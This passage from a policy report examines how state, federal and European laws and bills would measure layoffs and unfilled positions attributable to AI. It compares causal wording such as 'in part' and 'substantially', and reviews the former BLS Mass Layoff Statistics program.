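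New York legislators have proposed a different way to cover jobs lost without layoffs. National Law Review describes two bills, one of which would require annual reports. The other, the "automation displacement protection act", would require employers with at least fifty full-time workers to give notice of technological displacement. It counts eliminated positions and large cuts in hours over twelve months, not just dismissals within a short period, so it might include a firm that shrinks by not replacing people who leave. Employers would also have to name the vendor of the AI system. Fines for willful violations would reach $10,000 a day, which would give employers a much stronger reason to answer.

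### Connecticut's Public Act 26-15

Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in May 2026, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Since October 1, 2026, one short section has required employers that file a federal WARN notice to also tell the state Labor Department whether the job cuts are "related to" their use of AI or another change in technology. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) leaves the form of the question to the labor commissioner. The section itself sets no penalty and does not require the department to publish the answers.

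Unlike New York, Connecticut wrote the question into a statute, so employers can't treat it as optional. But a yes is hard to interpret. It could refer to AI or to any other new technology, unless the commissioner decides to ask about them separately. And "related to" is so broad that an employer could honestly answer yes even if AI had only a small role.

Honest employers would give different answers about the same layoff depending on which of the three states' wording they followed. The table applies each state's wording to five hypothetical layoffs of 100 workers each. The entries rely on a plain reading of the wording because courts and agencies have not yet interpreted it.

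| Cause of the layoff | New York: technology "contributed" | California: "in whole or in substantial part" | Connecticut: "related to" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over all 100 jobs | Yes | Yes, for 100 jobs | Yes |
| AI takes over 40 jobs; a lost client accounts for 60 | Yes | Probably, for 40 jobs | Yes |
| AI takes over 3 jobs; a lost client accounts for 97 | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| The company cuts staff to pay for AI it will use elsewhere | Unclear | Probably not | Probably |
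| A sorting machine without AI takes over all 100 jobs | Yes | Yes, for 100 jobs | Yes |

Employers in New York and California must describe the technology, so those states could later separate layoffs involving the sorting machine from those involving AI. Connecticut could not do this from a yes alone. The states' totals will therefore not be comparable, and adding them would mix layoffs that AI caused with layoffs it barely affected.

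The same Connecticut law requires the Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy at the University of Connecticut to assess ways to track layoffs and displacement linked to AI, including the effect on entry-level jobs, and to recommend what additional data the state should collect. This study may prove more useful than the question on layoff notices. The report is due on January 1, 2027, three months after employers had to start answering the question, so the legislature chose the question before it had the institute's recommendations.

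### European redundancy notices

Employers in the European Union already have to give reasons for large layoffs. Directive 98/59/EC, the EU's 1998 law on collective redundancies, covers dismissals for reasons unrelated to the individual worker. Its thresholds are mostly lower than the American ones. Countries can choose between two sets of thresholds, one of which applies to at least ten dismissals within thirty days at a workplace with 21 to 99 workers, and at least thirty at a workplace with 300 or more.

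An employer considering such dismissals must consult workers' representatives and tell them in writing its reasons, how many workers and which categories it plans to dismiss, and how it will choose them. It must also notify a public authority and give its reasons. The dismissals normally can't take effect for at least thirty days after that.

The European system is more likely to expose a false reason, because workers' representatives see the employer's explanation while the plan is still under discussion and often know which tasks new software has taken over. The penalties can also be much heavier. German courts have treated dismissals as void when the employer failed to notify the authority properly, which could cost a company far more than $500 a day.

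European employers may also have less reason to hide technology's role. American employers can generally lay people off without giving any legal justification, so mentioning AI can only invite questions. French law accepts technological change as a ground for economic dismissals, and Spanish law accepts technical grounds. Employers there may want to cite new technology to help justify dismissals. This could bias the data in the opposite direction from New York's, with employers overstating technology's role.

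The directive lets employers give their reasons for layoffs in their own words, so one that has automated its claims desk can truthfully write "reorganization". It does not require authorities to categorize the reasons or publish totals, so it produces no European count of layoffs due to AI. National authorities could add a standard question about automation to the form employers already have to file, and compare the answers with what employers told their workers.

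Even with lower thresholds and compulsory reasons, notice laws would cover only dismissals. An insurer in Lyon that dismissed eighteen of its sixty clerks in one month would have to explain why to the French authorities. If it instead left eighteen posts unfilled over a year, as Alder did, it would not have to notify anyone.

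## Regular employer reports in New York's AI Labor Information Act and the federal Clarity Act

Two American bills would require employers to report jobs they leave unfilled because of AI, which layoff notices do not include. New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act in June 2026, and Governor Hochul appears not to have signed or vetoed it by early December. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill in Congress, would require similar figures every quarter from publicly traded companies and federal agencies. The bills differ in how large a role AI must have played before a job counts, so an honest employer could report several times as many jobs to New York as to the federal government.

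### What New York would require

The New York bill covers any business "doing business in the state" that employs more than fifty people, and any publicly traded company of any size (New York State Senate, 2026). The first version, from January 2026, covered only businesses resident in New York, and private ones only if they had more than 100 employees. The final wording reaches much further because it doesn't require the fifty people to work in New York. A Texas software company with sixty employees, one of them a salesperson in Buffalo, would probably have to report. The bill doesn't limit the figures to New York jobs either, so a national retailer might include jobs it had cut in Ohio.

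It also doesn't say when an employer should count its staff. Suppose Alder were in New York and had eight employees besides its clerks. It would start the year with 68 people and end it with 50, one too few to be covered. A firm could therefore drop out of the data because of the job losses the state wants to measure.

By March 1 each year, a covered business would have to give the state Department of Labor three estimates for the previous calendar year:

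- the number of employees displaced, or whose hours it reduced, "due in full or in part" to the use of AI;
- the number of employees hired, or whose hours it increased, for the same reason;
- the number of "positions previously filled" that it has decided not to fill, again for the same reason.

Alder would report no displaced employees and eighteen unfilled positions. The estimate of unfilled positions can understate displacement. In the case where Alder's claims grew by a tenth, displacement was twenty-four, but six of those jobs had never existed, so they were not "previously filled". An employer could also call a hiring freeze temporary and argue that it hasn't decided anything.

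The estimate of displaced employees counts a worker who loses two hours a week the same as one who loses a job, so a total of 500 could mean 500 dismissals or slightly shorter shifts for 500 workers at one chain of stores.

The bill doesn't define "displaced" or "artificial intelligence", so one employer might count a simple scheduling program as AI while its competitor doesn't. The Department of Labor could settle such questions, because the bill requires it to write standard forms and lets it add reporting requirements. The Business Council of New York State calls this power a blank check, and employers have reason to worry about requirements that change every year. But the department will need the power to make employers' answers comparable. It could also use it to ask for occupations, which the bill leaves out. Without them, the state might learn that insurers had left 400 posts empty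 but not that the posts were for claims clerks.

Employers would also have to describe what they use AI for, how often and for how long, how people oversee it, and how they protect sensitive personal data. These descriptions are hard to aggregate, but the information on frequency might help researchers study jobs, since Bonney and colleagues found that headcount decreases were more common at firms that used AI in more business functions.

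The department would have until June 29, 120 days after March 1, to publish a summary by sector, location and business size. If Alder left a post empty in February 2026, it would appear in a public total about sixteen months later.

An employer that failed to report could be fined up to $500 a day, or $182,500 for a full year. It would have ninety days after the state notified it to correct the violation, and if it did so to the labor commissioner's satisfaction, the commissioner would have to waive or reduce the fine. The bill sets no separate penalty for a wrong estimate and has no audit provision of its own, so an employer that filed on time and entered three zeros would probably never pay a fine, even if the zeros were wrong.

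The state has some ways to check a report of zero displaced workers. It could compare the report with state wage records, which would show that Alder had hired far fewer people than it lost. It could also compare the report with the automation checkbox on the employer's layoff notice. A company that left the box empty in October and reported forty displaced workers the following March would have given the same agency contradictory answers.

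### The governor's decision

The Assembly passed the bill in early June and the Senate passed it on June 4, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026). The votes were 105–35 in the Assembly and 38–22 in the Senate (Whittaker, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*). FastDemocracy (2026) records that the Assembly's version, A.9581-B, formally replaced the identical Senate bill on June 4, so news of the governor's decision may appear under either number.

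New York's legislature sends bills to the governor in batches, often months after passing them. Once a bill formally reaches her, she has ten days, excluding Sundays, to act on it (City & State, 2025). The AI Labor Information Act was still waiting in September (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026). By November 23, Hochul had signed 40 bills and vetoed 21 from a batch of 61 (Clark, *Full list*, 2026). The AI bill that drew attention in that batch was a different one, which would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their answers may be wrong.

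Hochul vetoed the warning bill, and her reasons may indicate how she sees the AI Labor Information Act. She objected to the bill's "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" (Campbell 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Employers could say the same of a law that demands identical reports from a bank and a 51-person dental practice. However, Hochul created the checkbox on layoff notices, so she presumably wants this kind of data. She has also signed other AI laws, including one this year that limits the chatbot features available to children (Lewis 2026, *Here's where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul*).

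Hochul could also sign the bill on condition that lawmakers change it next year, an arrangement known as a chapter amendment. She negotiated such deals on at least five of the 61 bills. The law firm Thompson Coburn thinks an amendment might delay the first reports (Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026)). As written, the law would take effect immediately, and employers would have to file reports on 2026 by March 1, 2027. If she signed in late December, they would have two months to reconstruct the reasons for a year of staffing decisions that they had no duty to record. A delay would lose little useful information, because those first reports would be mostly guesswork.

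### What the Clarity Act would require

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the federal *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on November 5, 2025. The bill covers publicly traded companies and federal agencies. The Labor Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to decide which private companies must also report, choosing those with a significant workforce, value or effect on employment in a region or the country. Alder, a private firm with a few dozen employees, would almost certainly not have to report. Including federal agencies is useful because the Census Bureau's business survey leaves government out.

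Within thirty days of the end of each quarter, an employer would have to report four numbers for its American workforce:

- people laid off because AI had replaced or automated the functions they performed;
- people hired because of AI;
- positions occupied during the previous quarter that the employer has decided not to fill because AI had replaced or automated their functions;
- people the employer is retraining, or helping to retrain, because of AI.

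In each case the effect must be "substantially due" to AI. The bill defines AI by reference to a 2020 federal law, but it doesn't define "substantially due". Employers would also have to give their industry codes, but not the occupations of the workers affected. The bill doesn't count cuts in hours.

In June 2026, Oracle disclosed that its workforce had fallen from 162,000 to 141,000 in a year, according to National Law Review. The same filing said that Oracle's adoption of AI had led to workforce reductions, but investors could not tell from it how much of the 21,000 decline was due to AI. The Clarity Act would require Oracle to report the number of U.S. jobs lost to AI every quarter.

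Read literally, the Clarity Act's wording on unfilled positions could make an employer report the same position twice. Suppose a clerk leaves a publicly traded insurer in February, and the insurer decides not to replace her. Her position was filled in the last quarter of the previous year, so the insurer would include it in its report for January to March. She also held it in January, so the insurer could have to include it again in its report for April to June. The bill's opening words, which tie each report to impacts "experienced" in that quarter, may rule out the second count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which would run the program, would need to say so in its instructions.

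The bureau would have to publish each quarter's results within sixty days of the quarter's end, which would give it thirty days after the employers' deadline to process their reports. The insurer's decision not to fill the February vacancy would be counted in a published total by May 30. Every other quarter, the department would also have to analyze the net effect on jobs.

The bill requires the bureau to publish the data underlying its reports, and it provides confidentiality procedures only for private companies. This suggests that the figures of a public company such as Oracle would be published under its name. But the bill also lets the department collect the data through an existing survey, including one run by the Census Bureau, which by law must keep individual replies confidential. The choice of survey could therefore determine whether the public sees company names. Publishing names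 would let employees and journalists challenge false figures, but companies would probably answer more frankly if their replies were confidential.

The Clarity Act requires companies to report but sets no penalty for failing to do so. A company that knowingly lied to the Labor Department could be prosecuted under the general federal law on false statements. Only 10 to 15% of businesses answer the Census Bureau's voluntary survey. Large listed companies would probably comply with the Act at a higher rate, since they employ people to meet reporting duties, but one with embarrassing numbers would have little to lose by skipping a quarter.

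Representative Steven Horsford, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 9352, on June 18, 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, 2026). Its co-leaders are Sara Jacobs, also a Democrat, and James Moylan, a Republican who represents Guam. Its operative wording is the same as the Senate bill's, so it also has no penalty and does not define "substantially".

### How "in part" and "substantially" change the totals

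Suppose a publicly traded insurer in New York cuts 100 jobs in one year. AI has nothing to do with 40 of the cuts. The insurer has three reasons for the other 60: new AI claims software, a lost contract and the merger of two offices. The software is the main reason for 15 of those 60.

| How large a role AI must have played | Where the wording comes from | Jobs the insurer reports |
|---|---|---|
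| Any role | New York: "in full or in part" | 60 |
| A significant role | Clarity Act: one reading of "substantially" | 15 to 60 |
| The main reason | Clarity Act: a stricter reading of "substantially" | 15 |
| The only reason | An abandoned draft of California's law: "in whole" | 0 |

The insurer could truthfully report 60 jobs to New York and 15 to Washington because the two questions differ by one word. A reader comparing the totals might wrongly conclude that AI had displaced four times as many jobs in New York as in the rest of the country.

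Neither number is necessarily the true displacement, which depends on what the insurer would have done without the software. AI was one reason, but not the main one, for cutting 45 of the jobs. If the lost contract and the merger would have ended those jobs anyway, AI displaced at most 15 people, and the New York figure is too high by at least 45. If the insurer would have kept the 45 jobs without the software, AI displaced them too (lawyers would call it a but-for cause), and a count of main reasons misses them. Asking employers how many of the jobs they would have kept without AI would come closer to measuring displacement than either bill does, although employers would still have to guess.

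Counting job by job works even less well for unfilled positions. In the earlier case where a departing client took a fifth of Alder's work, displacement was only six jobs. AI still played some part in Alder's decision to leave eighteen posts empty, so Alder would report eighteen to New York. If the Clarity Act covered Alder, the company could report six by dividing the posts between the two causes, eighteen by treating AI as a substantial reason for each, or zero by attributing each to the client's departure. Because the posts were identical, Alder cannot tell which are empty because of AI and which because of the client.

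The wording changes the count of hires too. Suppose the insurer also hired 50 people, and AI was one of the reasons for 30 of those hires and the main reason for 10.

net loss under "in part" = 60 − 30 = 30 jobs

net loss under "main reason" = 15 − 10 = 5 jobs

"In part" will tend to inflate hires at growing companies, which can credit AI with some share of almost any new business.

The broad wording of New York's act makes it harder for employers to deny AI's role in a layoff. An employer can deny that AI was a substantial cause without quite lying, because "substantial" has no clear threshold, but it would struggle to deny that AI played any part. Broad wording isn't enough without an obligation to answer, since New York's checkbox asked only whether technology "contributed" and nobody ticked it. For early warning, the act's wording should miss fewer cases of displacement but produce more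 false alarms.

Governments could avoid choosing between the two by collecting both the number of jobs for which AI played any part and the number for which it was the main reason. New York's Department of Labor could probably do this through its power to design the forms, and the Labor Secretary could do it through a clause that allows requests for other information. Reporting both numbers would at least show how much of the total depends on the wording.

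New York legislators have changed the causal wording once. An earlier print, published by the New York State Senate, referred to "increased use" of AI, at least in the hiring estimate. The final bill says "use". If Alder's AI system did the same work in 2027 as at the end of 2026, its use would not have increased, so under the old wording Alder could arguably have omitted from its report any clerks it did not replace in 2027. The change makes the reports more complete, but employers will have to keep attributing vacancies to a tool they installed years ago, even as it becomes harder to remember how the office worked without it.

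### Whether employers can attribute jobs reliably

In June 2026, GovAI, an AI policy research organization, reviewed six bills on AI and work, including the Clarity Act. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* treats whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI as a key open question. The answer probably depends on what the AI does.

David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, is one of the bills' main critics, but he accepts that the link between AI and job losses can be clear when a company replaces customer support agents with chatbots. The link is harder to identify when AI makes workers more productive. Suppose 400 office workers each save two hours of a forty-hour week because software drafts their reports. The company could do the same work with 380 people, and over the next year it might leave twenty vacancies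 unfilled. No manager could name the twenty jobs that AI took, and many would attribute the vacancies to a tight budget. In *The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act Will Only Create Confusion*, Kertai (2025) therefore expects the data to be inconsistent and of little value.

State Senator George Borrello, a Republican, put the objection more simply in the New York debate: "how do we really know AI is impacting it?" He wondered whether the bill would count a business that used ChatGPT for its advertising instead of hiring someone. The bill's text covers this case fairly well. A business that gave the work to ChatGPT after its marketer left would have to report an unfilled position, but a business that never had a marketer would not.

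Employers share reasons to understate AI's role to a government and to overstate it to investors, so the errors in their inconsistent answers are unlikely to cancel out across thousands of reports, as random errors roughly would. A steady bias would leave the trend intact, since a doubling of displacement would still appear as a doubling if employers always reported half the true number. But the bias is unlikely to stay steady, because executives changed how they talk about AI and layoffs within a single year.

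Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, worries that lawmakers will draw faulty conclusions from the totals. He also thinks AI changes too fast for yearly reports, and suggests that New York get more timely information from AI developers. Developers' records, however, don't show how many people their customers stopped hiring, so they could complement employer reports but not replace them.

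The reports would be more reliable if the agencies checked some of them. New York's labor department could sample employers that reported no displacement and ask those whose headcount fell sharply in the wage records to explain why. It could also ask a finance manager and a personnel manager at the same company to estimate displacement separately. If their estimates were usually close, the state would have some evidence that employers can attribute job losses to AI, and if they were far apart, it could publish a range instead of a single figure. Neither bill requires such tests.

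### Arguments for and against the reports

Unions and sponsors mostly argue that a government can't plan for job losses it doesn't know about. The AFL-CIO, the Communications Workers of America and the Teamsters joined State Senator Michelle Hinchey and Assemblymember Harry Bronson in urging Hochul to sign the bill. New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) says that a recurring dataset would help New York decide where to invest in retraining. Hinchey also told the Senate that nobody knew what the state's unemployment system would need. New York State AFL-CIO's *Legislative Alert* (2026) adds the good argument that the bill complements the state's layoff law, which would never have caught Alder.

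Other arguments for the bills are weaker. Hinchey's written justification cited almost 55,000 layoffs from AI in 2025, nearly 5% of all layoffs nationally. The numbers match the tally by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, so the 5% is almost certainly a share of publicly announced job cuts, which are a small part of all layoffs. A union leader in Rochester called the bill a "break wall against the AI tsunami", but a reporting requirement doesn't prevent job losses.

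In Washington, Hawley cited projections that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20% within five years (Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025)). The ordinary unemployment rate would show a rise that large, so quarterly reports would be more useful earlier, while losses were still confined to a few industries. Jacobs argued more modestly that nobody yet knows when, how or how much AI will change the workforce.

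Horsford said that too many companies use AI "as cover to push workers out", according to Office of Congressman Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026). If he is right, some companies would report those layoffs to the Labor Department under his bill as caused by AI, and the published total would include them. The bill requires that AI replaced the functions of the people laid off, which should discourage such claims a little, but unlike California's new law, it doesn't ask companies to name those functions.

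Opponents in New York object most to the fines and the paperwork. Borrello called the bill "very onerous" and said it would drive businesses out of the state. The Business Council says the state would be punishing businesses for failing to report data they can't isolate. That overstates the risk, since the bill asks only for estimates and fines businesses for not reporting. The paperwork is a more serious burden, especially for a company with fifty-five employees and one person in personnel. Even if it had cut no jobs, it would have to describe its AI systems, their oversight and their data protection every year. Those descriptions would be most of the work but would reveal little about displacement.

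The Business Council also expects federal law to override the state's reporting requirement before long, which would waste what employers spent on the reports. The Clarity Act in its current form would not override it, because it does not mention state law. If the Act passes unchanged, large listed companies could have to report to both governments under different definitions.

Kertai says companies might also hold back on AI to avoid the stigma of appearing on a public list of AI layoffs. That would be a real drawback, but a company can stay off the list much more easily by deciding that AI was not a substantial cause than by giving up a tool that saves it money. The stigma is therefore more likely to distort the reports than to slow adoption. The risk is smaller in New York because the state would publish only totals, although the bill doesn't promise to keep individual reports confidential.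 The state's public records law protects trade secrets, but a count of unfilled positions might not qualify.

Kertai also argues that the Clarity Act would duplicate federal data on hiring and layoffs. But those data don't record AI's role or identify jobs that employers have decided not to fill. He would prefer to add better definitions of AI to existing Census Bureau surveys. The Clarity Act already allows the Labor Department to collect its numbers through those surveys.

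Borrello likewise thought that the state could simply run a survey. Surveying a few thousand employers would cost businesses far less than requiring annual reports from every covered company, and employers would have less reason to hide the truth if the survey were confidential. They could ignore it, though, as most ignore the Census Bureau's. New York could get most of the benefit of its bill by requiring a sample of employers to answer, with the same fine the bill sets for those that refuse. But a sample large enough to describe insurers statewide might include only one or two in Rochester, too few to show whether the city was losing its claims clerks.

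## Federal statistics on layoffs and AI use

Borrello's survey idea has a federal precedent. From 1984 to 2013, with a break in the early 1990s, the Bureau of Labor Statistics identified large layoffs from clusters of unemployment claims, and state officials asked each employer for the reason. Employers almost never named automation. The program ended in a round of budget cuts. Three bills now in Congress would have federal agencies collect data on AI at work, mostly through surveys.

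### How the Mass Layoff Statistics program worked

A 1982 job-training law called for data on permanent mass layoffs and plant closings, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics started the Mass Layoff Statistics program in eight states in 1984. State agencies already knew who had applied for unemployment benefits and which employer each applicant had left. The program's trigger was at least fifty new claims against one employer within five weeks (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Mass Layoff Statistics Program*, 1997).

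The state agency then contacted the employer, about thirty days later according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Extended Mass Layoffs* (2013). The agency asked whether the workers would be out for more than thirty days, how many people the layoff covered, why it happened, and whether the employer expected to recall anyone. The Bureau counted an extended mass layoff if at least fifty people lost work for more than thirty days.

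The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Mass layoff events and initial claimants for unemployment insurance* reports that only 34 to 38% of clusters of unemployment insurance claims became extended mass layoffs in any year from 1996 to 2003. The rest were short shutdowns, or cuts that left fewer than fifty people out of work for long.

Unlike layoff notices, unemployment claims are counted even if an employer decides that the notice law doesn't apply to it. But many people who lose a job never file a claim. In Hyman and colleagues' test in California, 58% of laid-off workers filed within ten weeks. At that rate, an employer would have to lay off about 86 people to produce fifty claims (50 ÷ 0.58), and more to produce them within five weeks, so Alder could have laid off all sixty of its clerks without triggering a call.

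The Bureau published results quickly, but its first counts were incomplete. In mid-February 2013, six weeks after the quarter ended, it reported 1,674 extended mass layoffs for the fourth quarter of 2012. Once the state agencies had finished their interviews, the count was 2,123, so the first figure was about a fifth too low.

### How rarely employers named automation

The table shows the reasons employers gave in that quarter, from Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Reason for layoff*.

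| Reason, fourth quarter of 2012 | Layoffs | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal work or vacation | 851 | 150,186 |
| Business demand, mostly completed contracts | 704 | 145,269 |
| Employer refused to say or did not know | 306 | 60,294 |
| Financial issues | 117 | 31,173 |
| Organizational changes | 69 | 24,614 |
| Automation or technological advances | 3 | 427 |
| All other reasons | 73 | 12,529 |

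Automation accounted for 0.1% of the workers. In the first quarter of 2012 it had also accounted for three layoffs, out of 1,294.

The layoffs in each category add up exactly to the total, so each layoff appears under only one reason. If a company automated some work while cutting costs, its layoffs would probably appear under cost cutting. In the same quarter, cost cutting and restructuring together accounted for 17,222 laid-off workers, forty times as many as automation.

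The Bureau had already addressed this problem for relocation. From 2004, it asked every employer with a non-seasonal layoff whether the layoff included moving work to another of its own locations or to another company. It asked those that said yes whether the new location was abroad and how many of the layoffs resulted from the move. In 2012, employers reported moving work in 137 layoffs and gave an organizational reason for 49% of them. A list of main reasons would have recorded those layoffs only as restructuring. The Bureau did not ask a similar question about automation.

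The relocation answers also show how hard it is for employers to count job losses by cause. The 137 layoffs involved 187 identifiable relocations, but employers could give the number of workers affected for only 112 of the relocations, or 60%. Moving a department to another city is much easier to identify than giving the staff new software, so employers would probably have more trouble counting jobs lost to AI.

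The program's coverage was weakest for the kind of work AI affects most. The Congressional Research Service (2008) thought the program probably understated layoffs from offshore outsourcing, particularly among white-collar service workers such as accounting clerks at financial firms. Their offices seldom lay off enough people at once to produce fifty claims.

Still, the Bureau published only totals, so an employer risked little by naming automation to the interviewer. The low figures are therefore somewhat better evidence than New York's empty checkboxes. They probably mean that automation rarely caused a mass layoff by itself in 2012, when few programs could do office work. They are little help in estimating how often employers automated jobs and let the staff shrink by attrition.

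### Why the program ended

The Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped the program twice for lack of funds. The first time was in November 1992, although 49 states were taking part, and data collection did not resume until April 1995. The second followed the automatic spending cuts, known as sequestration, that took effect on March 1, 2013. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Extended Mass Layoffs in 2012* (2013), the agency had to save more than $30 million, 5% of its budget, by the end of September. To protect its core programs, it dropped this program, one other, and its statistics on green jobs. The last monthly release, Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Mass Layoffs* (2013), came out that June.

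The states still process the claims that served as the trigger, so the main cost of a revival would be the interviews. The final count for 2012 was 6,500 extended mass layoffs. If 36% of clusters became extended layoffs, as in earlier years, the states had to contact about 18,000 employers, or about 70 each working day and between one and two per state. But the work was uneven, and in 2012 the program began interviewing only a sample of California employers in administrative and support services, which include temporary help. A revived program could add a question about AI, modeled on the relocation questions, but it would still miss Alder.

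### The three bills

None of the three bills would bring the interviews back. They differ in what they would collect and in who would pay for it.

| | AI DATA Act | AWARE Act | AI Workforce PREPARE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill and lead sponsor | S. 4742, Mark Kelly (Democrat) | H.R. 9381, Tim Walberg (Republican) | S. 3339, Jim Banks (Republican) |
| Introduced | June 10, 2026 | June 22, 2026 | December 3, 2025 |
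| Latest known step | Referral to the Senate labor committee | House committee approval, 19–14, June 25, 2026 | Senate subcommittee hearing, July 29, 2026 |
| Main source of data | Surveys of businesses and households | For the Bureau of Labor Statistics to decide | Surveys, voluntary company data and layoff notices |
| New money | "Such sums as may be necessary" | None | $22 million through 2030 for four programs; none for the research hub or survey questions |

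The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (AI DATA Act, 2026) would write into law a monthly employer survey of job openings, hires and separations, a household survey of time use, and surveys that follow the same people for years. The Bureau already runs all three kinds of survey. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly (2026) argues that some of them lack express authorization, which leaves them vulnerable. Authorization would help a little, but the layoff program also began with a statute and still lost its funding.

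The bill's most useful change would require the monthly Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey to group its results by occupation. The survey now publishes them by industry and region. Monthly figures on claims clerk hiring would show a freeze like Alder's if enough insurers had one. But the survey samples only about 21,000 workplaces, too few for reliable monthly estimates for hundreds of occupations, and the bill doesn't call for a larger sample.

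The bill would also have the Census Bureau add questions to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey about AI use and about related changes in hiring, separations, job openings and demand for particular occupations. Census would publish the answers quarterly for ten years. It already reports AI use every two weeks but has asked about jobs only in two supplements, so the gain would come from asking about jobs regularly. The bill would not stop Census from changing the wording partway through, as it did in November 2025.

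The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement (AWARE) Act* (2026) would amend the 1913 law that created the Department of Labor. It would require the Bureau of Labor Statistics to include AI use in its "full and complete statistics" on working conditions and to start collecting the data within eighteen months. The bill's findings mention hiring, vacancies, hours, wages and contracting, but its provisions, as introduced, require statistics only on AI use. CHRO Association's *Newly introduced bill would expand data collection on AI job impacts* says the Bureau would also have to collect data on AI's effects on hiring and wages. The committee amended the bill before approving it, which may explain the difference.

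In *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Robert C. "Bobby" Scott*, Scott (2026) objected for the committee's Democrats that the bill would give the "already underfunded" Bureau of Labor Statistics work that the Census Bureau largely does, and no money to do it. One Democrat, Donald Norcross, voted for the bill. Scott's point about money is strong, but the duplication is only partial, because the Census survey leaves out government and gets few replies from large firms, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics has its own surveys of employers and workers. Congress had also told the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2019 to plan how to collect data on automation and AI, according to Office of Representative Tim Walberg's *Chairman Walberg Leads Bill to Modernize Workforce Data for Age of AI* (2026).

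The **AI Workforce PREPARE Act** is the broadest of the three and the only one that would require employers to attribute job losses to AI. AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and bills, reproduces the text. The Department of Labor would set up an AI Workforce Research Hub within ninety days to publish regular analyses and plan for different levels of AI impact. It could hire up to twenty experts on temporary appointments. The department would have to pay for the hub from existing training and research funds, and the requirement to run it would lapse after four years.

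Five federal surveys, including the Current Population Survey, would get new or better AI questions within a year. The questions would cover the type of AI, how often people use it, and which occupations and tasks it affects most. A pilot project would track how workers move between at least fifteen occupations. That could show which jobs people take when they would otherwise have become claims clerks, but only for people who had already worked in another job.

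The bill would also amend the federal WARN Act. If AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff that requires a notice, the employer would have to state:

- that AI was a substantial factor;
- the type of AI and how the employer uses it;
- an estimate of the percentage of the job losses attributable to AI;
- any steps it took to retrain workers first.

An insurer that dismissed 100 clerks, 40 of them because of AI, would report 40% as the share due to AI. The Labor Secretary would have 300 days to issue guidance on what makes a factor substantial and how to estimate the percentage. This would improve on California's new law, which leaves the same term undefined. Employers could comply by making a good-faith estimate, which protects those who guess honestly but makes a low figure hard to challenge. The section also doesn't assign anyone to collect the statements from state and local governments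 and produce a national total.

The Conference Board's *Congress Considers Legislation on AI Labor Impact and Data Collection*, a briefing from a business research group, predicts that companies will worry more about mandatory disclosures like this one than about voluntary reporting. It advises them to be ready to support with evidence any claim about AI's role in their staffing decisions.

Another provision would test the government's forecasts. Each year the department would publish a range for employment in at least fifteen occupations two, four and eight years ahead. The range would normally run from the 20th to the 80th percentile of the forecast, so it should contain the actual outcome 60% of the time:

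0.60 × 15 = 9 occupations out of 15

If only four of the fifteen fell inside their ranges, the forecasters were probably overconfident. The department would have to publish such scores and compare them with those of simpler methods, such as extending past trends. The first two-year forecasts could come due more than three years after enactment, shortly before the hub's mandate expired.

### Common definitions and linked records

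Economists had asked for better data before any of these bills appeared. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer* (2025), signed by more than forty economists and policy experts, urged the Labor Secretary on September 9, 2025, to make timely data on AI and jobs a top priority. The signers held different views on how AI would affect work. They included four Nobel laureates and two former Federal Reserve chairs, according to MacKenzie's *Over 40 leading economists urge the Secretary of Labor*. In March 2026, nine senators from both parties sent a similar request to the Labor Department, the Bureau and the Census Bureau (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

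At the July 2026 Senate hearing, Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, asked Congress to set standard definitions "so that we compare apples to apples", according to an account republished by Senator Jim Banks's office. The three bills already share a definition of AI, taken from the same 2020 law that the Clarity Act uses. That definition is broad enough to include a simple program that an insurer may have used for a decade to predict which claims are fraudulent. The PREPARE Act would let agencies narrow the definition in their surveys, for example to language models. A shared definition of AI would not by itself make the figures comparable, because the bills and state laws differ on how much of a role AI must have played in a layoff.

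Liya Palagashvili, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, asked the agencies to link businesses' survey answers to their actual hiring and pay. She also asked for wage records that include occupations and for a timely measure of new one-person businesses. That measure would help show whether firms were replacing employees with freelancers or people were using AI to work for themselves.

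The AI DATA Act would do less than Palagashvili proposed. Its annual report would "overlay" AI use by industry on data about hiring and separations. Suppose 30% of insurers use AI, all insurers are the same size, and hiring across the industry falls by 10%. The insurers using AI might have cut hiring by a third while the others changed nothing, or every insurer might have cut hiring by a tenth because claims fell. The industry figures would be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them would require records that follow each firm.

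The Census Bureau can most easily link the survey answers to the wage records because it holds both. Passing the linked data to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) is harder, because Census builds its list of businesses partly from tax records that federal tax law doesn't let BLS see. The PREPARE Act would require a study of how to give outside researchers secure access to individual records but provide no money to carry out the study's proposals.

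### What confidentiality protects

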